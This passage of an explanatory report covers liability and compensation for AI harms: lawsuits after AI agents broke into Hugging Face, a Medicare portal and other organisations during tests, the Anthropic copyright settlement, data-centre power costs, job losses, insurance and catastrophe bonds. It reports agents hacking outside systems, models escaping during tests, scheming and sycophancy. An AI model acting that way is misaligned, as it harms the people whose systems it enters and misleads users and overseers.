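In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*). Alabama opened an investigation later that month. At the end of September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

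California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this makes it a public nuisance. The Associated Press reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from risky ones. OpenAI says it takes the problem seriously and has strengthened its safeguards.

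A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or safe streets. The state can sue without identifying an injured individual, so the approach suits a danger that many people share. California used it against companies that had promoted lead paint, and they eventually agreed to pay $305 million. Courts elsewhere have been less receptive, and in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to the marketing of opioids. Bonta will also need to persuade a judge that the danger he describes is serious enough now, because much of it lies in what future agents might do, whereas lead paint was already on the walls of people's homes.

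The profit would also be difficult to calculate. OpenAI earned nothing directly from a test that went wrong, so the state would have to estimate how much the company gained by testing cheaply or releasing products sooner. Neither of the remedies Bonta wants is designed to compensate Hugging Face.

### Other intrusions

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, and OpenAI later apologised. Hugging Face, by contrast, could defend itself because it noticed the attack on it. An organisation that learns of an intrusion three months late may no longer have the logs needed to find out what happened, and anyone whose records the agents reached has lost three months to take precautions. An apology that comes with an explanation closes part of what Santoni de Sio and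 Mecacci call the moral accountability gap.

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also got into outside systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations since April. Anthropic disclosed the cases itself and reported a fourth in September. These incidents support Delangue's view that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but misconfigured tests are also the kind of human error his critics had in mind.

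Some of the blame has gone to an outside contractor involved in the testing. In the United States, a company is usually not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but courts make an exception for work that is dangerous without special precautions. A test that prompts a powerful model to hack, with its restrictions reduced, seems a good candidate for that exception. The developer also chose the contractor and decided which model to hand over. The victim should be able to claim compensation from the developer, which could then recover the contractor's share under their contract.

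| Case | Who suffered the harm | Who disclosed it | Who has paid | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and other families against Character and Google | Children and their families | The families, by suing | Settlement terms are secret | How much Character can still pay, and the suits that have not settled |
| Raine against OpenAI | A 16-year-old and his family | His parents, by suing | No reported payment | Causation, and whether the design was defective |
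| Wan against OpenAI | A 31-year-old and her family | Her parents, by suing | No reported payment | The same questions, with harder medical evidence |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No reported payment by OpenAI | The LASST and California suits, and the request for computing power |
| Medicare portal | The Australian government, and possibly people with records there | OpenAI, about three months later | No reported payment | What the agents reached, and any claim by Australia |
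| Intrusions by Anthropic's models | Four outside organisations | Anthropic | No reported payment | How the cost should be divided |

Most entries in the "paid" column are blank or secret, and in none of the intrusions is the developer known to have paid the organisation its models entered. This doesn't prove that developers escape payment, because some companies may have compensated victims privately, and few lawsuits filed in 2025 and 2026 would have reached judgment by now.

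These cases are also a poor sample of the harm AI has done. The chatbot suits mostly concern deaths, which makes them worth taking for a lawyer, and the families had written records of what the chatbot said. Someone who became more anxious after months of bad advice, and deleted the conversations, is much less likely to sue. So is someone in a country where lawyers don't work for a share of the award, as some American lawyers do. On the other hand, plaintiffs choose which messages to put in a complaint, so the allegations may make a chatbot look more to blame than a full trial would.

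Often only the developer knows what happened in an intrusion. LASST's complaint includes a May attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software, that became known only after the attack on Hugging Face. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases in which agents behaved problematically. Many of these may be harmless, and nobody outside the companies can yet say how many reached someone else's computer. If developers disclose more intrusions in 2027 than in 2026, that could mean their agents are escaping more often or that their staff have started checking for intrusions.

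## Payments for harm from building the models

No developer is known to have paid an organisation that its models broke into, but Anthropic has begun paying $1.5 billion to authors and publishers for copying books while building its models. Building AI can cost outsiders money even if the finished system works as intended. Developers copy people's books, their data centres compete with households for electricity, and their products may reduce demand for some kinds of work. Authors can most easily trace their loss to someone who could compensate them. Electricity customers can do so less easily, and workers hardly at all.

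### Authors

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the company downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries, starting in 2021, although it could have bought many of the same books. In 2024 it began buying millions of printed books, cutting off their bindings, scanning the pages and throwing away the paper.

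Judge William Alsup assessed each of these acts separately under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. He held that training the models was lawful because it was "exceedingly transformative" and the authors did not claim that Claude gave users copies of their books. Scanning the purchased books was also lawful, since each scan replaced a paper copy Anthropic owned. But keeping a permanent library of pirated books was unlawful, and buying the same titles later did not undo the harm.

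The authors also argued that AI models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup assumed this was true but held that copyright does not protect authors from competition. He compared their complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. This left the authors with a claim only over the stolen copies, although the competition could cost them far more.

Alsup then let the three authors sue on behalf of nearly everyone who held rights in a registered book from two of the pirate libraries. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so Anthropic's theoretical liability exceeded $70 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The two sides settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion, about 2% of that maximum. Another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

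Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at $3,127 per claimed work, after about $122 million in lawyers' fees and other costs. Rightsholders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 listed works. If a publishing contract is still in force, the publisher normally takes half, so a novelist might receive about $1,560. The first payments went out in late November 2026. They were about $2,200 per work, or 70% of the total, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores* (2026). The rest will follow once Anthropic has paid its last instalment into the fund.

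Anthropic's copyright settlement pays $3,000 per work, far more than the price of a book, which is roughly what Anthropic avoided paying for each copy. The amount bears little relation to anyone's actual loss, because American copyright law sets a normal minimum award of $750 per work whatever the loss. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that the settlement pays four times that minimum.

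Most of the downloaded books earn their authors nothing from the Anthropic settlement. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication. It also had to be registered either before the download or within three months of publication. An author in Nairobi whose publisher never registered the book in the US therefore usually gets nothing. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* reports that people had claimed about 7% of the pirated works by May. That figure somewhat overstates how many books the settlement left out, because the seven million pirated copies included duplicates.

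Writers of unlisted books can still sue. But American law generally denies the fixed awards to anyone who registered their copyright after the infringement began, so they would have to prove their actual losses, which might be the price of one copy. Writers who accepted the settlement gave up only their claims over Anthropic's copying up to 25 August 2025, and can still sue over anything Claude writes.

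The settlement amount also isn't tied to how much Anthropic earns from its models. AI Central's *Just Take the Cash* (2026) observes that the surviving copyright claims depend on how many copies a company made and how it got them. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times (2026), so the $1.5 billion settlement equals about 17 days of revenue. The settlement is therefore a poor way to share the profits of AI, though it gives other developers a good reason to buy the books they train on.

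Courts have since disagreed about the larger questions. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. But he rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren and thought a flood of competing works could often defeat a fair use defence. In November 2025 a court in Munich held OpenAI liable because its models had memorised song lyrics. That same month, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it.

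Neither Alsup's ruling nor the settlement binds other courts, and AI Central counts roughly 125 copyright cases still active against AI developers. Some authors who left the Anthropic class have filed a new suit against Anthropic and five other companies. Unlike the Anthropic settlement, some other settlements provide continuing payments to creators by licensing future use of their work. Universal Music's October 2025 settlement with Udio, which makes AI-generated music, included licences for a new service.

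### Electricity customers

A data centre's meter and grid connection can help trace the costs it creates for other electricity customers, even though they have no stolen copy to point to as evidence. Utility regulators in the United States already try to charge each group of customers for the costs it causes, which is close to Shue's contribution principle.

The principle can fail when a utility builds equipment for a data centre that then uses less power than it promised. Suppose the equipment costs $100 million a year and the data centre pays in proportion to the share of its planned power that it uses. If it uses 40%, it pays $40 million, and the utility's million other customers pay the remaining $60 million, or $60 each.

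Utilities have introduced special tariffs to prevent this. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved one for AEP Ohio that makes large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they ask for, even if they use less. The commitment lasts up to 12 years. In the example, the data centre would pay $85 million and everyone else $15 each. Tariffs like this also discourage developers from reserving power in several places for a data centre they will build only once.

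A data centre can raise other customers' bills even if it pays for all its own equipment, because it competes with them for a limited supply of power. Suppose a region's customers need 100 units of generating capacity at $50 each, and a data centre needs another five. If the extra demand pushes the price to $80, the data centre pays $400, and the other customers pay $8,000 instead of $5,000. The extra $3,000 goes to the owners of power stations, and a tariff that covers only the data centre's own costs leaves the other customers paying it.

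PJM, the electricity market for 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, DC, serves 67 million people. Its independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion that customers owed for capacity in 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. The $9.3 billion comes to about $140 a person, though businesses pay part of it. The estimate covers all data centres, including those that stream films, so AI developers caused only some of that cost.

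Growth in electricity demand does not always raise bills. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. The effect on prices depends on whether the grid has spare capacity, so charging every data centre the same penalty would overcharge some.

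Several proposals in Congress would put more of the cost on data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the No Harm Data Centers Act, a House bill from April 2026 that would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure demands. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a Senate bill with sponsors from both parties, would direct the federal energy regulator to protect other customers from the costs of data centres' power use and transmission. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it, but still had to amend it and vote on final passage. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would make data centres disclose their energy and water use and meet efficiency standards to keep certain tax benefits.

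The first bill's effect would depend on what "full cost" includes. If it meant only wires and power stations, customers in the example would still pay the extra $3,000. If it included the effect on everyone else's price, a regulator would have to estimate what the price would have been without the data centre. Federal law leaves household electricity rates mostly to the states, so state regulators would still decide much of what people pay.

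### Workers

A worker who loses out to AI has no direct measure of the loss, such as a meter reading, to rely on. The best-known evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap concerns one group and not the whole labour market, and the paper's title includes the words "No Widespread Displacement".

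Remote work is a rival explanation. People can do many of the most exposed jobs, such as programming, from home, and a company whose staff rarely meet may hire fewer beginners because beginners are harder to train that way. Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment, which is evidence against AI replacing young graduates in large numbers but does not rule out a smaller effect. Suppose a tenth of young graduates would normally work in the most exposed jobs and 19% of those jobs disappear. If two-thirds of the affected graduates find other work, unemployment among all young graduates rises by only about 0.6 percentage points.

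Even if AI explained the whole gap, nobody could trace it to one company. An insurer that would once have hired ten trainees to process claims might now hire eight and use software that can run on models from three developers. If one developer had withdrawn its model, the software would have switched to another, so no single developer is a but-for cause of the lost jobs. Higher interest rates and the insurer's decision to let staff work from home could also have affected its hiring. Nobody can say which two of the rejected applicants would have got the jobs.

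Better evidence would not solve the problem. Even if the insurer had written in a memo that it cut the two posts because one particular model could do the work, the applicants would still have had no right to be hired, and selling a useful product is lawful even when other people lose their jobs as a result. Alsup made a similar point to the authors about competing books. Market-share liability would not help either, because it divides a loss among companies only after a court has found that their product wrongfully caused it.

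### Settlement, tariff, tax or public fund

These differences in traceability lead to different remedies.

| Remedy | Who benefits | What they must show | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Authors and publishers | That they own a listed work | The developer that copied it | Pays nothing for competition from AI |
| Tariff | Other electricity customers | Nothing, because the regulator works out the costs | The data centre | Misses increases in the market price |
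| AI-specific tax | Whoever the legislature chooses | Nothing about who caused the loss | AI companies, or their customers if prices rise | Also discourages harmless uses |
| Public fund | People who meet its rules | Usually that they lost income or need help | Taxpayers, AI companies or both | Depends on politicians to keep it going |

The remedy for workers has to be a tax, a fund or both, since a tax raises money and a fund pays it out. Warner has proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund that would spend revenue connected with the depreciation of AI data centres on retraining, tuition and grants to employers that keep their staff. Depreciation is the yearly deduction a company takes for ageing equipment.

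Anthropic (2026) discusses several possible taxes in a policy framework on AI and jobs, including levies on AI companies' revenue, on their computing power, and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The company says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but is not yet ready to advocate any of these taxes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains. WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026) reports this, along with talks between Sam Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders about a public wealth fund that would own shares in AI companies.

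How much a tax raises can depend heavily on whether it applies to profits or revenue. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, so a tax on its profits would have raised nothing. A 1% levy on its revenue would have raised $163 million. The government could spend that on wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If the insurance replaced half the loss, a worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 a year would get $7,500, and the levy would cover about 22,000 such workers for a year.

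A levy on tokens would be harder to aim at job losses, because a nurse checking a dose would pay the same rate as an employer replacing its staff. Developers might pass any of these taxes on to their customers. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says there is little evidence about who would end up paying.

That agenda explains how the company will spend the $200 million it has committed to work on economic disruption. The money will fund outside research on topics such as retraining, income support and giving workers a stake in AI's growth. Universities, research institutes and experienced non-profits can apply, mostly for $5 million to $30 million each, but individuals cannot apply for themselves.

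A displaced worker might receive money from a basic income trial, but only if the researchers picked them. Losing a job to Claude would not entitle anyone to a place, so this money is not compensation. If the $200 million did go to displaced workers and there were a million of them, each would get $200. Anthropic does accept some forward-looking responsibility. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that some displacement may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology, and that Anthropic's responsibility is "to prepare for it and respond to it". It does not say that Anthropic owes anything to people who have already lost work.

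### Whether progress creates a debt

Many people would say that displaced workers are owed nothing. Electric light put lamplighters out of work and automatic exchanges did the same to telephone operators, but neither group had a claim against the inventors. Customers had never promised to keep buying those workers' services. If inventors had to compensate everyone whose work their products replaced, improvements could become too expensive to introduce, and everyone else would be poorer.

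This is a strong objection to lawsuits but a weaker one to public support. Economists often justify a new technology by saying that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. That argument gives the losers no reason to accept the change if nobody compensates them, and under the benefit principle, the winners should pay. The lamplighters' children also found other work, often better paid. If AI became a general substitute for human labour, which Anthropic considers possible in its framework, there might be much less other work.

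Governments and industries have sometimes paid people displaced by lawful changes. In 1962 the United States began helping workers who had lost their jobs to imports, though Congress let the programme lapse for new applicants in 2022. In 1960 employers in the ports of the American West Coast agreed to pay about $5 million a year into a fund for dockworkers, who in return accepted new machinery. Dockworkers did not have to show which machine had replaced them. But they had a union that could close the ports, and young people applying for trainee jobs have no comparable power.

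Paying only people displaced by AI would also be hard to defend. Someone whose employer went bankrupt needs the money just as much. Officials would also have to decide whether AI caused each job loss, which neither they nor the courts can do. It would be simpler to support everyone out of work and have AI companies pay part of the cost.

Ordinary unemployment insurance, however, would not cover many of the young people in the Stanford study, because it normally requires a recent job. Anthropic's framework proposes monthly payments that would also cover new entrants who have searched for work without success, but it recommends them for a recession with unemployment of about 10%. The American rate was 4.3% when the company published the framework, so a graduate shut out of programming this year would not get the payments even if Congress had adopted the plan.

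## What the insurance market shows

Private companies sell very little insurance against job loss, partly because a recession would bring most of the claims at once. AI claims could also arrive together, and insurers have begun to limit how much of that risk they accept. Their decisions are evidence of which AI losses private markets will cover.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers do best with many similar, independent risks, a limit on each loss, and a record of past losses to set prices from. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 hospitals, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing €10 million to an AI agent. It expects 100 claims a year and will rarely get more than 130. If it charges each hospital €13,000 a year, €10,000 for the expected loss and €3,000 as a margin, it can pay the claims in almost any year.

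Now suppose all the hospitals use agents built on the same model, and the only danger is a flaw that would make every agent cause harm at once. Each hospital's risk is still one in a thousand, but the insurer has no claims in most years and €1 trillion of claims in the year the flaw takes effect. It would need about 770 years of premiums, at €1.3 billion a year, to pay those claims.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same distinction to the Financial Times, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but that they can't price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

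A catastrophe caused by a frontier model fails the other tests too. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so an insurer can't average its losses over many of them, and nobody knows how large the worst loss could be. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) adds that the technology is too new and changes too fast to have a stable record of damage. Even a good record of what agents did in 2025 might be a poor guide to what they will do in 2027.

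A risk that fails these tests can still be insured. An insurer can always limit its own loss by capping the policy's payout, as American insurers did for the first nuclear reactors, but somebody else then bears any loss above the cap.

### Taking AI out of ordinary policies

Most American business insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published wording that excludes generative AI from general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Insurers could start using it in January 2026. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI to include any machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", a description that would fit the invoicing agent.

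The broadest version excludes any injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job. Some insurers have gone further. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* quotes a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the customer's alleged use of generative AI.

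Insurers have to file AI exclusions with state regulators. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 such filings by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April.

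That title is probably an overstatement, because a filing allows an insurer to use the wording in one state but doesn't show how many policies contain it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), a Verisk executive who helped write the standard wording said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting it. As late as November, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* called the rollout limited.

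The exclusions might not change much for the hospital. Standard general liability policies already exclude damage to electronic data, so the deployer would have turned to its cyber or professional liability policy. A patient injured because the hospital had to postpone an operation could lose more, since the deployer's general policy might have paid for bodily injury before the exclusions.

Insurers' caution about AI doesn't prove that ordinary AI losses are too risky to cover. They treated computer attacks similarly. They first paid some claims under old policies that didn't mention such attacks, then excluded them and sold separate cyber insurance. But businesses could already buy cyber policies when ISO excluded that risk, whereas Rosanes found no replacement coverage for AI that state regulators had approved.

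### What the new policies cover

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. If a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly when the insurer assessed it but only 85% later, the policy could pay the resulting damages and legal costs. Such a policy is much better suited to a measurable decline in quality than to harm from an agent that completes its task by breaking into a hospital's systems.

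Bloomberg Law describes other restrictions. Some insurers cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. The software firm in the invented case would have declared that its agent chases invoices, so its insurer could argue that logging in with a stray password fell outside that purpose. Other insurers exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most products built on a large language model.

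Developers also have trouble buying enough cover. In October 2025, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That would pay for fewer than 30 losses the size of the hospital's. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money instead. It may have bought more insurance since.

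### Anthropic's warning to its investors

Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the exposure. The company also called the AI insurance market "nascent and evolving" and said it might be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes both statements.

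A prospectus is pessimistic because companies list every risk they can think of, so that shareholders can't later complain of being misled. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The statement is also a developer's opinion, not an insurer's estimate.

Trout (2025) finds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the largest property and liability policies are in the low billions, and that a company holding several might have $20 billion in coverage at most. He puts the surplus behind all such insurance in the United States at about $1.1 trillion. One $1 trillion catastrophe would use up nearly all of it, leaving little to pay claims from hurricanes and car crashes. Existing policies also normally exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure,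 so he concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

#### Who bears the uncovered loss

Shareholders bear an uninsured loss first, but only up to what the company owns. Anthropic, which is unusually rich, had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and it raised roughly another $105 billion in November, excluding the shares its founders sold. If it caused a $1 trillion catastrophe and victims could collect all of that money, about $237 billion, they would still be about $763 billion short.

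Victims probably couldn't collect all of it. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. If it went bankrupt and its suppliers had valid claims for half of that, the victims would have to share the money with them and would get about $164 billion. Anthropic also couldn't rely on the valuation of around $1.5 trillion that investors gave it in the offering, because few would buy new shares from a developer that had just caused a catastrophe.

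Victims, their own insurers and taxpayers bear the rest. Taxpayers pay for emergency services and much of the medical care even if the government never compensates anyone.

Trout finds little evidence that the largest developers lack the assets to pay court judgments against them, but he considers only losses that insurers might cover, up to about $20 billion.

### When insurers make accidents rarer

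Insurance can make people less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can reduce it by making customers pay the first part of each loss, charging risky customers more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. American car insurers also fund an institute that crash-tests new cars. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, asks when such efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

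His answer is that there must first be a reason why companies take too little care without insurance, and the insurer must then be able to correct the problem and have enough reason to do so.

Trout thinks frontier AI clearly meets the first condition. Developers are racing for customers. Safety research costs a lot at the start and much of the benefit goes to rivals, so each developer does too little of it. One terrible accident could ruin the reputation of careful and careless companies alike, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Trout thinks insurance could help most with large accidents that harm strangers, who can't take their business elsewhere as customers can. An example is a model that escapes during a test and commits crimes on other people's computers.

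The second condition is much harder to meet. If several insurers competed for five very valuable customers, they might cut prices and skip inspections to win them. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then have a financial reason to want the others inspected, much as reactor owners do. He doubts this would happen by itself, so he wants a law requiring the major developers to buy catastrophe cover. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because it would then be insuring itself.

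Some evidence for compulsory cover comes from the oil and gas industry. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made producers post bonds against environmental damage. Some small producers with poor records left the business, and producers abandoned fewer wells. But an oil and gas insurer can learn who is careless because spills and abandoned wells are common enough, while an insurer of AI catastrophes might not see a claim for decades.

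Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging precedent. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods on how companies handle break-ins. Insurers often steer customers to lawyers, who discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong because a plaintiff might obtain the report. That reduces the insurer's bill but makes the next break-in harder to prevent. Trout thinks strict liability would reduce this problem.

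An insurer that owes at most $20 billion also gains no more from preventing a $1 trillion accident than from preventing a $20 billion one. Trout expects precautions against the smaller disaster to reduce the chance of the larger one too. That seems plausible for precautions such as better containment of agents, but it is less likely for a danger that appears only in much more capable models.

### A catastrophe bond

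Daniel Reti, who runs a start-up that measures AI risk, and Gabriel Weil want to bring in investors from outside the insurance industry. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, already do this for hurricanes and earthquakes by selling catastrophe bonds. A $400 million bond for AI might work like this:

1. A developer sets up a separate company to hold the money.
2. Hedge funds and funds that specialise in disaster risk buy the bonds. The separate company puts their $400 million into safe assets.
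3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, here 12%, or $48 million.
4. If no catastrophe happens before the bond expires, the investors get their $400 million back.
5. If one does, the separate company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that much of their principal.

The victims therefore don't depend on whether the developer or an insurer is still solvent, because the money is already there.

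Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose 2% of their principal in an average year. They think investors would demand that 2% plus four to six times as much for taking on such an uncertain risk, so the coupon would be 10% to 14%. At 12%, investors in the $400 million bond would receive $48 million a year and lose an average of $8 million.

#### What counts as a catastrophe

The contract has to define the event that costs investors their money. It could require a court judgment, which would be accurate but might take years. It could name something measurable, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources. Victims would then get money sooner, but the measurement might miss a real catastrophe or be triggered by a harmless event. The contract could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set total. Nobody would have to prove whose model was responsible,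 but a careless developer would share the consequences with careful ones.

Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two, so that a measured event freezes the money and a court later confirms who is liable. One reader of their article asked what would happen if an AI system tricked a person into helping it, or if models from several laboratories worked together. Lawyers could argue about such cases for years, and investors who might lose $400 million would have a strong reason to fund the litigation.

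#### What the price would reveal

Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. Everyone else could also use the coupon rates to compare developers. If one had to offer 12% and another 18% for the same bond, investors would evidently consider the second more dangerous.

The level of the coupon is harder to interpret. A coupon of 24% could mean that investors expect to lose 4% a year, or that they expect to lose 2% and strongly dislike a risk they don't understand. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than developers had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they distrusted the definition of a catastrophe, or because they feared losing the money just as their technology shares collapsed, though some could protect themselves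 by betting against those shares. The price would also be almost no guide to the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to collect the principal or the damages.

Reti and Weil's first bonds would be too small to influence a rich developer much. They imagine five developers each paying about $10 million a year, enough to support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $10 million every 80 minutes. Doubling such a payment would hardly change how the company tested its models. Reti and Weil hope the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, partly because governments might make the bonds a condition of a developer's licence. Even then, investors would cover at most 0.5% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

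### A government backstop

A government could promise to cover what private insurers and investors can't. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from business policies, so Congress passed a law in 2002 requiring them to offer it. After a large enough attack, the government now pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a yearly limit of $100 billion for the programme. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover some of the money from policyholders afterwards. Britain's scheme, Pool Re, pays the Treasury for its guarantee.

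The main objection to a government backstop for AI is that it subsidises risk-taking. Suppose a developer with $237 billion has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and carries $20 billion of insurance. If the government paid everything above the insurance, the developer would keep its $237 billion after the accident, so its shareholders would have much less reason to insist on caution. The developer would also receive for free a guarantee worth $98 million a year.

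Trout suggests that the government act openly as insurer of last resort and set each developer's premium according to its risk. In this example the developer would pay $98 million a year, or $49 million if better safeguards halved the risk. Trout admits that for a disaster nobody would survive, the premium would be a tax on imposing the risk, which the government could spend on safety.

But nobody knows the right premium, because it depends on the same unknown probability as Weil's punitive damages. Politicians also find it hard to keep charging people for disasters that haven't happened. The American flood insurance programme undercharged many homeowners for decades, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt.

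The government could also attach conditions to its promise, such as regular inspections and the right to stop a release. Nobody would need to know the exact probability of a catastrophe, but the inspectors would have to be able to recognise a dangerous model.

The backstop would also work better if it started above the developer's assets instead of just above its insurance. In the example, the insurers would pay the first $20 billion and the developer the next $237 billion, which would wipe out its shareholders. Only then would the government pay the victims the remaining $743 billion. Shareholders would have as much to lose as they would without a backstop, so it would protect the public without rescuing the company. The government would have to write this order of payment into law beforehand, because after a catastrophe it might be tempted to save a developer whose models ran half the country's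 software.

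## Duties that developers and governments have taken on

For now, governments mostly let developers decide how much risk is too much, though a government with the power to stop a release would have to decide this itself. Some laws require developers to explain how they make the decision, and some developers have promised to let outsiders observe the process.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains how engineers in dangerous industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The engineers first try to remove each hazard. If they can't, they make an accident less likely or less severe. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

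British safety regulation lets a risk owner accept a risk only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must take a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose better containment for AI agents would cost a developer €3 million and prevent €2 million of expected harm. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the British test would probably require it. If the containment cost €100 million, the developer could refuse.

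Feakins and colleagues treat AI developers as risk owners. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. As the risk owner, the developer may then accept the remaining scheming. A developer might also accept that training makes its model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

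In both examples the developer accepts a risk that falls mainly on other people. A sycophantic model may hurt its maker's reputation, but the user may come to harm by following its advice. Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much remaining risk they will tolerate, but later give the decision to the risk owner. The two statements are compatible in the nuclear industry, where a regulator can reject the operator's safety case, but most frontier AI developers don't need anyone's approval.

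The method is also hard to apply to the worst risks. Engineers usually weigh a harm's probability against its severity, but the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, as Feakins and colleagues note. Any chance of it, however small, would then justify any expense. Feakins and colleagues think the British test can help, but someone still has to decide how much a small reduction in that chance is worth, and a developer that expects to earn billions from a release is poorly placed to decide this impartially.

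According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the directors. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

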